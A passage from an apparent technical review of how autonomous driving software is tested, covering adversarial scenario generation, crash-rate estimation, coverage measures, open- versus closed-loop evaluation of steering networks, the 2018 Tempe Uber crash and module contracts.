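For example, suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s in both parent scenarios. One has a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 1 m/s, so the time to collision is 10 seconds. The other has a gap of 45 metres and a closing speed of 9 m/s, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. A child with the 10-metre gap and the 9 m/s closing speed has a time to collision of only 1.1 seconds.

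Dangerous features don't always add up like this. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that placing more cars around the ego vehicle can slow traffic so much that the danger falls. Child scenarios also resemble their parents, so a search may report the same failure many times. The paper describes an analysis of 330 scenarios from DoppelTest, a tool that searches in this way. Fifty-two ended in a crash, but only four of the crashes were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in road users that should not have affected the ego vehicle.

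Breeding works for a short list of parameters, but less well when the other car can change its behavior throughout the run. A car that chooses between five accelerations every half second has about 95 trillion possible courses in ten seconds. Testers therefore use reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive the other car. The network observes both cars and picks an acceleration, and the training program rewards it when the danger score gets worse for the ego vehicle. After many runs, the network becomes an adversary that can respond to the ego vehicle's actions. In one set of experiments that Li and colleagues report, adversaries trained in different ways caused between 256 and 290 crashes, and between 5.9% and 36.7% of these were not the ego vehicle's fault.

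### Scenarios from crash reports

Real crashes are another source of difficult scenarios. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report every collision, with a short account of what happened. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used these accounts to test Autoware, an open-source driving system.

They collected 387 reports and removed the rear-end collisions, which left 180. A language model, DeepSeek, then answered questions about each one, such as how many other road users were involved, where they were relative to the self-driving car, and in what order they turned, braked or changed lanes. The program searched its map for a stretch of road that fitted the answers, and the language model wrote the missing parts of a scenario file.

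Ji and colleagues merged similar crashes and dropped the simplest, which left 33 scenarios. They split these into blocks, such as the weather, a vehicle or one of its manoeuvres, made variants of each block, and recombined them one block at a time. Two variants at each of five levels would give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 scenarios, counting those produced at each level. The method expanded the original 33 scenarios to 4,373.

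Building a scenario step by step helps to diagnose failures. If Autoware fails only after the program adds a cyclist, the cyclist probably triggered the failure. Ji and colleagues found that many of Autoware's failures to move off came after they added a vehicle in front of or behind it.

They ran 1,832 of the scenarios and counted 1,788 cases of unexpected behaviour:

| Behaviour | Cases |
|---|---|
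| Jerky or abrupt driving | 1,143 |
| Failure to reach the goal or stop in the right place | 223 |
| Failure to move off | 185 |
| Collision | 179 |
| Wrong response to a signal or obstacle | 58 |

The total may make Autoware look worse than it is. Almost two thirds of the cases concern smoothness, for which the limit is strict. Acceleration may change by no more than 0.9 m/s² within a second, so a driver who takes a second to build up to gentle braking at 2 m/s² breaks the limit. The program also infers collisions from sudden changes in deceleration rather than from contact, so a few of the 179 may be hard braking.

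Ji and colleagues report that 73.7% of the collisions happened in rain or fog, and conclude that Autoware performs poorly in such weather. Whether this follows depends on how many of the scenarios had rain or fog. If three quarters of them did, collisions were no more likely in that weather than in other conditions.

Crash reports also cover only crashes that have already happened, mostly with earlier software in a few Californian cities. Leaving out rear-end collisions narrows the selection further, because they make up about half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record.

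### What language models get wrong

The language model in Txt2Sce correctly extracted the number and type of the other road users from the reports in about 97% of cases, their positions in 88% and the order of events in 90%. If these errors are independent, about one description in four contains at least one of them. Ji and colleagues corrected the errors by hand before generating the scenarios, and 31 of the 33 scenarios then matched the original accounts. In the other two, the vehicles moved at the wrong times. Without the corrections, the scenarios might still have been useful as tests, but not as reconstructions of real crashes.

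A language model can also invent a scenario from a request such as "write a dangerous cut-in". *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies that use generative models for testing, most of them to create or modify scenarios. It reports impressive results, but also 27 limitations. A common limitation is that the models do worse on situations that are rare in their training data, which is a problem because rare situations are the main reason to generate scenarios.

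These models take minutes to write scenarios that would take an engineer hours, but somebody still has to check the result. In RoadLogic's last step, a program compares the finished run with the formal description. This is a good way to automate part of the checking, but it doesn't test whether the description itself is right.

### Estimating a crash rate

A search for crashes gives little information about how often they would happen. If it finds 50, the car being tested may be dangerous, or the search may have tried only cut-ins that occur once in a lifetime. Importance sampling can concentrate on dangerous cases and still estimate the crash rate.

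If one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than 10 metres, and the ego vehicle crashes in a tenth of these and in no others, its true crash rate is one in 100,000 cut-ins. Ordinary random sampling would take about five million runs to produce 50 crashes.

If the tester instead makes half of all runs short-gap cut-ins, 500 of 1,000 runs have a short gap, and about 50 of those end in a crash. Short gaps are 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road (one half instead of one in 10,000), so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is 50/5,000 = 0.01 crashes in 1,000 runs, or one crash in 100,000 runs, which is correct. The tester needed 1,000 runs instead of five million.

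The method depends on knowing how common short gaps are. If they occur twice as often as the tester believes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more runs won't correct the error. The method also depends on guessing correctly which cut-ins are dangerous. Suppose the ego vehicle also crashes in one in 100,000 cut-ins with a longer gap, perhaps because its detector fails on an unusual trailer. Its true crash rate is then about two in 100,000. But the 500 runs with a longer gap have only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash, so the tester will almost certainly report half the true rate.

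Li and colleagues also describe subset simulation, which divides a rare event into less rare steps. If one in 100 cut-ins leaves less than 20 metres, one in 100 of those leaves less than 5 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a crash, the crash rate is again one in 100,000. Estimating each of these three shares takes far fewer runs than estimating the crash rate directly.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, combined importance sampling with learned adversaries. An adversary learns nothing from the uneventful moments that make up most traffic, so they trained theirs only on the moments that mattered for safety. The surrounding cars drove normally most of the time and adversarially at chosen moments, and importance weights corrected for how unlikely that behaviour was. The method can therefore estimate a crash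 rate, while an ordinary adversary only finds examples of crashes.

Many published evaluations make no such correction. Li and colleagues criticize the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems in the CARLA simulator, for adding up failures from easy, hard and impossible situations without accounting for how often such situations occur on real roads.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

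A program that only has to produce crashes will soon discover that it can ram the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues argue that this is a widespread fault in scenario generation. In their view, most methods ignore what the vehicle can do, such as how hard it can brake, and so reject systems for failing tests that nobody could pass. They support this with counts from earlier studies:

| How the tester produced the crashes | Crashes | Not the ego vehicle's fault |
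|---|---|---|
| Other cars at random positions, driving at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| AV-Fuzzer (evolutionary search) | 192 | 151 |
| DriveFuzz (random changes to the traffic) | 31 | 10 |
| Random traffic from the CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 |

These numbers measure blame, but a crash that is someone else's fault can still be avoidable. If a driver runs a red light 80 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, an attentive human could often stop, and the fifth rule of RSS requires the ego vehicle to do the same. A tester who discards every crash that another driver caused also discards the tests of whether the ego vehicle can cope with bad driving, which it will encounter often.

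It makes more sense to discard the crashes that nobody could have avoided. One way to find them is to replay each scenario with a reference driver, such as the competent-driver model described earlier, and discard the scenario if that driver crashes too. But a timid reference driver will crash in scenarios that a better one would survive, so this filter can also remove the hardest of the fair tests. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) used the system under test as its own reference. They counted a crash as avoidable if the same system would have avoided it with different settings. Such a crash is certainly avoidable, but this method would miss many avoidable crashes if the system drives badly at every setting.

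Li and colleagues prefer to calculate the limit in advance. Take an ego vehicle that is 24 metres from a crossing where it must give way. It is travelling at 10 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and can brake at 5 m/s². If it accelerates, it reaches the crossing after two seconds at 14 m/s, and then needs another 20 metres to stop behind any vehicle on the far side. Cars on the main road drive at up to 25 m/s. The right decision then depends on how far away the next of these cars is:

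| Distance of the approaching car | What the ego vehicle can safely do |
|---|---|
| Less than 50 m | Stop before the crossing, which takes 10 m |
| 50 to 60 m | Stop, or accelerate and cross first |
| More than 60 m | Stop, accelerate, or simply drive on |

Every row has a safe answer, so a crash is always the ego vehicle's failure. The calculation also identifies tests that are too easy. With the approaching car more than 60 metres away, a system that never looks at cross traffic would pass as well. (The conditions treat cars as points, so a real test would need a few metres more.)

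This approach applies only to tests in which the ego vehicle has to give way. Li and colleagues chose these tests because the other drivers only have to follow the rules, and their movements don't depend on the ego vehicle. That excludes cut-ins that force the ego vehicle to brake hard, since the other driver is in the wrong. Testing those cases still requires a reference driver or the RSS formulas.

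### Scenarios that would not happen

An avoidable crash may still tell a developer little if no real driver would behave like the other car, which might brake at 9 m/s² on an empty motorway or change lanes four times in ten seconds. A tester can rule out movements that a car couldn't physically carry out, as RoadLogic's motion planner does, but it is harder to decide whether a person would drive in a particular way. Testers can compare a scenario with recordings of real traffic, but these contain few examples of the rare behaviour that the tests are about, so a scenario unlike the recordings might be impossible or merely uncommon. People can also judge scenarios one at a time, as three authors did when they compared the 33 Txt2Sce scenarios with the original reports, but this isn't practical for hundreds of thousands of scenarios.

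In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism of Driving Scenarios*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could judge if a scenario was realistic. They turned simulated scenarios into text and asked three models several times whether each was realistic. They also altered positions and speeds slightly to see whether the answers stayed the same. All the scenarios came from DeepScenario, a collection whose makers had enforced strict realism constraints, so the right answer was supposed to be "realistic" every time. Llama 4 Maverick gave that answer in 80% of cases, Mistral Small 3.2 in 74% and GPT-5 in 61%.

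Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can judge realism to some extent. The test can't really show that, because none of its scenarios were known to be unrealistic. A program that always answered "realistic" would score 100%. GPT-5's low score may mean that it is a bad judge or a stricter one. Some of the altered scenarios may also have been unrealistic. The tool changes a position by a percentage. If positions are map coordinates, a 1% change moves a car that is 500 metres from the map's origin by 5 metres, which is more than a lane's width.

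Newer models would probably score differently, but they would also need a better test, one that mixes recorded traffic with scenarios that people have judged absurd. Until models have been tested this way, it would be risky to let one decide which scenarios count, since it might remove the strange ones that the developer needs to see. Importance sampling is a less drastic solution that keeps an unlikely scenario in the car's test but gives it a small weight. This requires an estimate of how unlikely the scenario is, which again has to come from real traffic.

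### What scenario coverage measures

Scenario coverage is the share of relevant situations that a set of tests or recordings contains. The hard part is listing those situations. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) starts from an American study that recorded ordinary people's driving and sorted the conflicts into 95 kinds, such as running off the road, turning across another car's path or meeting another car head-on. It uses this list to check which kinds a self-driving car has encountered.

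The recordings first have to be sorted. Yildiz and colleagues had people label clips of about ten seconds, and used these to train a large model that processes both pictures and text. That model labelled many more clips, which they used to train a small model that needs little computing power. The small model predicts the labels from data that the car's perception software already computes. Each step can pass on mistakes from the one before. If the small model mislabels a clip, the checklist may count a conflict that the car has never encountered.

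Even a correct checklist leaves out a lot. A cut-in with a gap of 55 metres ticks the same box as one with a gap of 10 metres, and the tick doesn't show whether the car handled it well. The list describes what happened to human drivers, so it has no entry for problems specific to machines, such as a detector that mistakes a shadow for a wall.

A finer measure divides each parameter into intervals and counts the combinations tested. Ten intervals for each of the five cut-in parameters give 100,000 combinations, of which 5,000 runs cover at most 5%. Coverage is this low even if the untested combinations are harmless, and adding a sixth parameter with ten intervals lowers it to at most 0.5%. The measure therefore depends at least as much on the tester's choice of parameters and intervals as on the tests. Ji and colleagues report that their 4,373 scenarios fall into 1,519 categories, which shows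 that the scenarios are varied but not what is missing.

Tests need to cover different road layouts as well as different traffic. Li and colleagues note that CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts in total. A tester who picks routes at random will therefore seldom send the car through one. It is better to list the types of junction first and then generate traffic for each.

All these measures also assume that a situation has been tested once the car has passed through it. Li and colleagues doubt this. Suppose a car brakes from 20 m/s and stops safely behind an obstacle, passing through 10 m/s on the way. A test that starts from that point at 10 m/s may end differently, because a planner that chooses its manoeuvre at the start may choose another one, such as steering around the obstacle. In that case the long run doesn't cover the shorter runs it appears to contain.

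### Does passing one scenario say anything about the next?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject scenario-based testing as proof of safety for a related reason. Developers cannot list every situation on the road and test the car in each, so the argument for safety has to assume that a car which passes the listed scenarios will also pass similar ones. They call the arguments for this assumption weak at best, and add that developers may fit the car to the test. If the list contains a cut-in at 40 metres, engineers will adjust the planner until it handles that case, which may not help with a cut-in at 33 metres.

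Li and colleagues have now provided some evidence on the first point by testing eight driving systems in simulation on merging, changing lanes and crossing junctions. They made each situation gradually easier, for instance by moving the approaching car farther away. A system that crosses safely in front of a car 50 metres away should also manage it at 55 metres. Five of the eight systems sometimes failed an easier test after passing a harder one. All four end-to-end systems did so, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests for the types of situation where this happened. Of the four modular systems, only Apollo did, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

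Changes that should make no difference also affected the results. Some systems passed a test but failed it after the tester rotated the whole arrangement of cars on the map. LMDrive, an end-to-end system, merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres away but waited when a second car was behind the first.

These results support the objection, though not equally for every system. Three of the modular systems never failed an easier test after passing a harder one, so for them a pass on a hard test was a better guide to the other tests. They still had many other failures. In roughly half to three quarters of the tests at crossings with a yield sign, seven of the eight systems misjudged whether they could cross in time. All eight are openly available, and commercial systems may be more consistent.

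The best reply is to use random sampling, which doesn't rely on similarity between tests. If a tester draws cut-ins at random from the logical scenario and the car passes 3,000 of them without a failure, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that it would fail fewer than one in 1,000 cut-ins drawn in the same way. This holds however erratic the car is, because the result describes the failure rate over the whole set of cut-ins, not how the car would handle any particular cut-in similar to one tested. Much lower failure rates can feasibly be shown in simulation. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million runs, which would take about 700 days on one simulator or one day on 700 simulators.

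Random draws also guard against overfitting, if they are new each time. Developers of machine-learning systems keep separate test data for the same reason. Once the engineers have seen which scenarios the car failed and fixed the fault, rerunning those scenarios can show whether the fault has returned, but no longer how well the car handles cut-ins in general. Running a fresh set costs little in a simulator but much more on a track.

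The reply only supports a claim about the set of scenarios that the tester described. The 3,000 cut-ins all have one other car and five parameters, with frequencies that somebody assigned. If the tester left out motorcycles, the result doesn't cover motorcycles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are right that no list of scenarios, however long, proves a car safe everywhere. A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If the scenario is realistic and a competent driver would have avoided the crash, the car has a fault, whatever other tests it has passed.

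## From component errors to vehicle behaviour

The four papers from 2017 and 2018 test different parts of a self-driving car, so a failure or a clean result means something different in each.

| | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (RSS) | Dreossi and colleagues | Pei and colleagues (DeepXplore) | Tian and colleagues (DeepTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | The car's driving decisions | An emergency brake together with its image classifier | Several networks trained for the same task | One steering network |
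| Access needed | True positions and speeds of everyone nearby | A simulation of the car, and the classifier's answers | Weights and neuron outputs of every network | Neuron outputs, and a human driver's steering angles |
| Test oracle | Safe distances and proper responses | A requirement in Signal Temporal Logic | Disagreement between the networks | Steering close to the human driver's |
| Loop | Closed | Closed, after an open-loop search for misclassified pictures | Open | Open |
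| Meaning of a failure | The car broke a rule and may be to blame for a crash | The simulated car violates its requirement when the classifier errs | At least one network is probably wrong about an image | The network steers unlike the driver on an altered image |
| Unknown after a clean result | Whether the sensors are right and other drivers stay within the assumed limits | The effect of untried pictures and intermittent errors | Errors that the networks share, and what the car would do | Whether smaller errors would build up |

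DeepXplore and DeepTest find errors in neural networks. A developer can learn about the car from these errors only by knowing which ones affect how it drives.

### Errors that fade and errors that build up

Some component errors don't affect how the vehicle behaves. For example, Inception-v3 failed to recognize a car at close range, but the emergency brake relied on radar at that distance. Dreossi and colleagues use the region of uncertainty to filter out such errors.

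Other errors look harmless in a component test but still take the car out of its lane. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s in the middle of its lane but points 1° too far to the left. It drifts sideways at 20 × sin 1° = 0.35 metres per second. If the lane marking is 0.8 metres from the car, the car reaches it after 2.3 seconds.

Now suppose the error switches between 1° left and 1° right every tenth of a second. The car moves 3.5 centimetres to the left, then back. The average size of the error is 1° in both cases, so an open-loop test that measures only this average gives both the same score.

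The constant error is dangerous only if nothing corrects it. As the car drifts, the lane markings move in the camera image, and a good network steers the car back. A recording of a human driver who stayed in the middle of the lane doesn't show whether the network would do this, because it contains no images from a car that has drifted.

An error in the angle of the front wheels is worse than an error in the car's direction, because it keeps the car turning. If the front wheels are 1° off, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 2.8 metres between its axles turns by about 7° in one second and ends up about 1.2 metres to the side.

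### Steering networks tested both ways

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the same steering networks in open and closed loop. They used Autumn and Chauffeur, two of the Udacity contest networks from the DeepRoad experiments, with PreScan, a commercial simulator. In the open-loop test, they compared each network's steering angles with those the simulator calculated from the road. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car.

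A network passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the middle of its lane. Over 50 scenarios, the two results differed in 44% of cases for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In each of these cases, the network passed in open loop and failed in closed loop.

For *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) added a third network, Komanda, and ran 90 scenarios. These covered every pair of values of 32 features of the road, weather and surroundings:

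| Network | Passed both | Passed only open loop | Passed only closed loop | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The open-loop test missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures. In one of them, the steering error was below 1° in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the middle of the lane. In the two cases that failed only the open-loop test, the road was too short for the car to drift any farther.

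Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that large open-loop errors reliably lead to dangerous driving, since 74 of the 76 tests that failed in open loop also failed in closed loop. But the car failed 83% of all closed-loop tests, so about 63 of those 76 would be expected to fail even if the two results were unrelated. The networks drove so badly in the simulator that rejecting every test in open loop would have matched the closed-loop results more often than the actual open-loop results did.

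The percentages also depend on the 2.5° limit. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it because a car with this error would be a metre off course after 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This assumes that a steering error is an error in the car's direction. If the angles describe the front wheels instead, the car would be about 4 metres off course, and the limit is far too lenient. If they describe the steering wheel, which turns much farther than the front wheels, the limit is too strict. The researchers could find no documentation of the unit. They report that halving the limit still leaves many disagreements, with open loop the more optimistic test, so this finding is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The percentages also vary with the choice of scenarios, as Chauffeur's share of disagreements rose from 34% in the first study to 63% in the second.

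Since a single simulation could take 20 to 30 minutes, they also looked for conditions under which the faster open-loop test would be enough. Their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time. Disagreement was easier to predict, because Autumn's two verdicts differed in about 95% of cases on curved roads. A developer could therefore at least learn where not to trust its open-loop results.

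### How well steering error predicts driving

Developers often use open-loop error to choose between versions of a network. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested this practice with 45 networks in the CARLA simulator. The networks differed in training data, design and training method. Each steered a car on 25 trips through a town, while another program controlled the speed.

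Among the half of the networks with the lowest steering errors, the correlation between mean squared error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or went the wrong way.

Four of the networks differed only in how Codevilla and colleagues tried to stop them from memorizing the training images. One method was dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and another was to alter the images:

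| Training method | Error, familiar town | Trips completed | Error, new town | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0014 | 92% | 0.0092 | 8% |
| Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 84% | 0.0074 | 20% |
| High dropout | 0.0007 | 76% | 0.0166 | 4% |
| High dropout and altered images | 0.0013 | 88% | 0.0051 | 36% |

In the new town, networks with lower error always drove better, but in the familiar town they always drove worse. Each trip accounts for four percentage points, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, a developer who chose the network with the lowest error in the familiar town would have picked the one that drove worst in both towns.

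Changing the test images raised the correlation more than changing the error formula did. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras pointing 30° to the left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. Using absolute error instead of squared error, without the extra cameras, raised it to 0.61. They expected that adding up errors over consecutive images would help further, because a constant bias is more dangerous than random noise, but it did not.

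The steering example suggests why. Adding up errors shows that a network is biased while the car follows the expert's path, but not whether the network would steer back after drifting. The side cameras help show this because they provide views like those from a car that points the wrong way.

### Newer end-to-end models

Many recent end-to-end models output a path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. An older open-loop measure is the distance between this path and the one the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven models and found no significant relationship between this distance and closed-loop driving. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures it prints give −0.14. With either value, seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

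NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores the consequences of a plan. It takes one recorded moment, simulates the car following its plan for four seconds, and moves the other road users as in the recording. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. The other three terms measure time to collision, comfort and progress.

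Wang and colleagues compared eight models' NAVSIM scores with their driving scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, and found a rank correlation of 0.90. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and they attribute its drop in rank to penalties for driving too slowly.

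This is encouraging for open-loop testing, but the eight models also differ in their sensors, designs and training data. A generally better model may do well on both benchmarks even if the effect of a particular software change on one score doesn't predict its effect on the other. In *DriveE2E*, a closed-loop benchmark from 2025, the model with the largest path error was also the worst driver. Open-loop tests can probably identify very poor models, but it is harder to use them to show that a model that scores well can drive.

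Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, studied an everyday manoeuvre, turning at a junction. They used 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. For the four tested models that had NAVSIM scores, plans succeeded on 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns. In closed loop, the same models passed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Most failures had little to do with traffic. The cars left the road, hit something stationary beside it, stalled or never took the turn.

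To find out why, Gao and colleagues then chose turns that the car normally passed with each of three models, and rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. Rotating it in the direction each model was sensitive to made the car fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Shifting it sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs, though that is a much smaller disturbance.

In another experiment, rotating each plan to correct the car's heading error, usually by less than 2°, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued only three. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because they show that small, uncorrected heading errors caused about half of these failures.

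Part of the gap between NAVSIM and closed-loop results may come from the simulators. Models passed an average of 64% of turns on the benchmark their developers had used, compared with 36% on the other two. Closed-loop scores can also be misleading. *Comfortably Stuck*, a 2026 study of Bench2Drive, cites evidence that models given a target point on the route learn to steer towards it as a shortcut. Such a model may complete a turn without having learned to interpret the road.

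### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

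| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and continuing along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continuing along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
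| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 110 metres away. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software allowed, the car could have stopped in 28 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and whenever it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore failed to recognize that she was walking across the road, although it had been detecting her for several seconds.

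The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision. The software was designed to brake at full strength only if that could prevent a collision, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the emergency, it would have slowed to roughly 18 mph over the same distance.

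The software was only partly responsible for the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately and supervising its operators poorly.

Testing the modules separately could easily have missed the software fault. A classifier test would have counted the wrong labels, but a steady wrong label might have done less harm than the changing ones. The planner might have passed a test with correct labels, because the software could predict a pedestrian's path from her observed speed as long as it kept recognizing her as a pedestrian. To expose the fault, a tester would have had to change an object's label while the object moved across the road and check the software's predicted path.

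### Testing the planner on its own

In a planner-only test, the simulator gives the planner the true position, speed and type of every object, so it doesn't have to produce camera images. Any crash must come from the software after the sensing stage, such as the planner or the controller that carries out its plan. This helps find mistakes in the planner's logic, but it can miss faults that appear only when the information is late or wrong.

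Both kinds of fault appear in the experiments that Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *SafePlanner*. They looked for planning faults in Baidu's Apollo 7.0 but ran the complete system, including its sensing software. Apollo's planner sorts each moment into one of 14 situations, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign. Kim and colleagues worked out from the code which situations could follow each other. They combined 30 of these transitions with 32 types of movement by one other vehicle, then used an evolutionary search to vary that vehicle's behaviour.

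The researchers ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced by hand to 15 causes. At most 113 of the 520 were collisions. In the others, the car got stuck or failed to complete a task, such as an emergency stop. When the researchers patched four of the causes, those problems disappeared, which supports their diagnosis.

One of these faults occurred at stop signs. Apollo places an imaginary wall at the stop line and removes it only while the planner is in its stop-sign mode. If the car recalculated its route after its front had crossed the line, the planner switched to lane-following mode and the wall stayed, so the car waited indefinitely. A planner-only test could find this fault because it doesn't involve the sensors.

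In a collision with a stopped vehicle, the sensing software detected the vehicle reliably only within about 20 metres. The car could have stopped in 6.5 metres at its maximum braking of 6 m/s², but the planner was designed to favour a comfortable ride and did not brake that hard. A test of the planner alone might never reveal this fault, because the planner would be given the stopped vehicle's position from much farther away and could stop gently.

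A tester can simulate sensing errors by adding them to the true list of objects. For example, the simulator might not report a stopped car until it is 20 metres away, remove it for half a second, or change its label. The test still needs little computation, but the errors have to resemble those of the real sensing software, including how long they last.

### Weighting perception errors by the plan

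Missing the car ahead is a much worse mistake than missing a parked car behind, but an ordinary detection score may count each as one missed car. The RSS paper proposed judging sensing by its effect on the planner's decisions. Philion, Kar and Fidler turned a similar idea into a practical score in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020).

They run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. For each possible future position x of the car, the planner gives a probability, p(x) with the true objects and q(x) with the detected ones. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

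D = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x))

To simplify, suppose the planner chooses only between braking and driving on. Given the true objects, it assigns braking a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the car ahead, the probability falls to 10%, and the score is 1.76. If the detector misses the parked car behind, the probability falls only to 89%, and the score is 0.0005.

A detector's score depends on the planner. If the planner ignores cyclists, missing them doesn't affect the detector's score, and a developer who corrects the planner has to score the detector again. The metric also compares plans one moment at a time. A detector error that turns every plan 1° to the left scores as small each time, although the errors can add up to a lane departure.

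### Contracts between modules

To draw a conclusion about the vehicle from tests of its parts, a developer has to state what each part needs and what it delivers. Engineers call such a statement a contract. Suppose a car must stop for stationary vehicles on a dry road at speeds of up to 20 m/s, and its developer writes these contracts:

| Part | What it needs | What it delivers | Distance at 20 m/s |
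|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Daylight and a clear view | Reports a stopped car in the lane at 60 m or more, and keeps reporting it | – |
| Planner | A continuous report of the stopped car | Requests braking at 5 m/s² within 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Brakes | A dry road and a continuing request | Reach 5 m/s² within 0.3 s and hold it | 6 m, then 40 m |

If all three parts fulfil their contracts, the car stops after 56 metres, at least 4 metres short of the stopped vehicle. If the sensing software reports the vehicle only at 50 metres, the car hits it at 7.7 m/s (17 mph), even though the planner and brakes fulfil their contracts.

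Writing contracts can reveal mismatches before anyone runs a test. In Tempe, the prediction software needed a record of Herzberg's movement, but the system discarded that record whenever it changed her label. In one of Apollo's faults, the planner allowed a lane change only if the lane centres were at most 3.8 metres apart. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner rejected the lane change and the car never reached its destination.

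The planner and the controller need a contract too. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, a 2026 study, points out that a planned path can score well in open loop even when the controller can't follow it accurately.

The parts will sometimes break their contracts, so the developer also needs their failure rates. These must be per approach to a stopped car, not per image, because a detector that misses a car in one image may keep missing it, as with the cow on the road. If each of the three parts breaks its contract in at most one approach in 1,000, then at most three approaches in 1,000 will involve a broken contract. Unlike RSS's redundancy calculation, this limit holds even if the failures are related, because it doesn't rely on one part to make up for another.

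The developer also has to measure these rates in the situations that the car's own driving creates. A sensing failure rate measured from recordings of human drivers may be too low for a car that drifts towards the edge of its lane or enters a turn at the wrong angle. A new planner can change the rate even if the sensing software stays the same, because it may take the car to places where the sensors work less well.

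So the developer still needs closed-loop tests of the complete car, to measure failure rates under realistic conditions and to look for situations that the contracts omit. The contracts make a crash in such a test easier to diagnose, because either one of the parts broke its contract or the contracts together were not enough to keep the car safe.

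## From simulation to the road

Closed-loop tests of a complete car are slow and sometimes dangerous on real roads, so developers run most of them in simulators. Liao and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, who named the gap between simulated and real tests as one of their main unsolved problems.

### What a simulator has to get right

A closed-loop simulator has to reproduce what the sensors record, how the vehicle moves and how other people react. An error in any of these can change the verdict of a test. Suppose again that the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 metres to stop:

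| Part | Error in the simulator | Simulated result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The images are too clear, so the software detects the car at 60 m instead of 20 m | Stops in time | Hits the car at 5 m/s (11 mph) |
| Vehicle dynamics | The simulated road is dry, but the real one is wet and allows only 4 m/s². The software brakes at 25 m | Stops 2.5 m away | Hits the car at 5 m/s |
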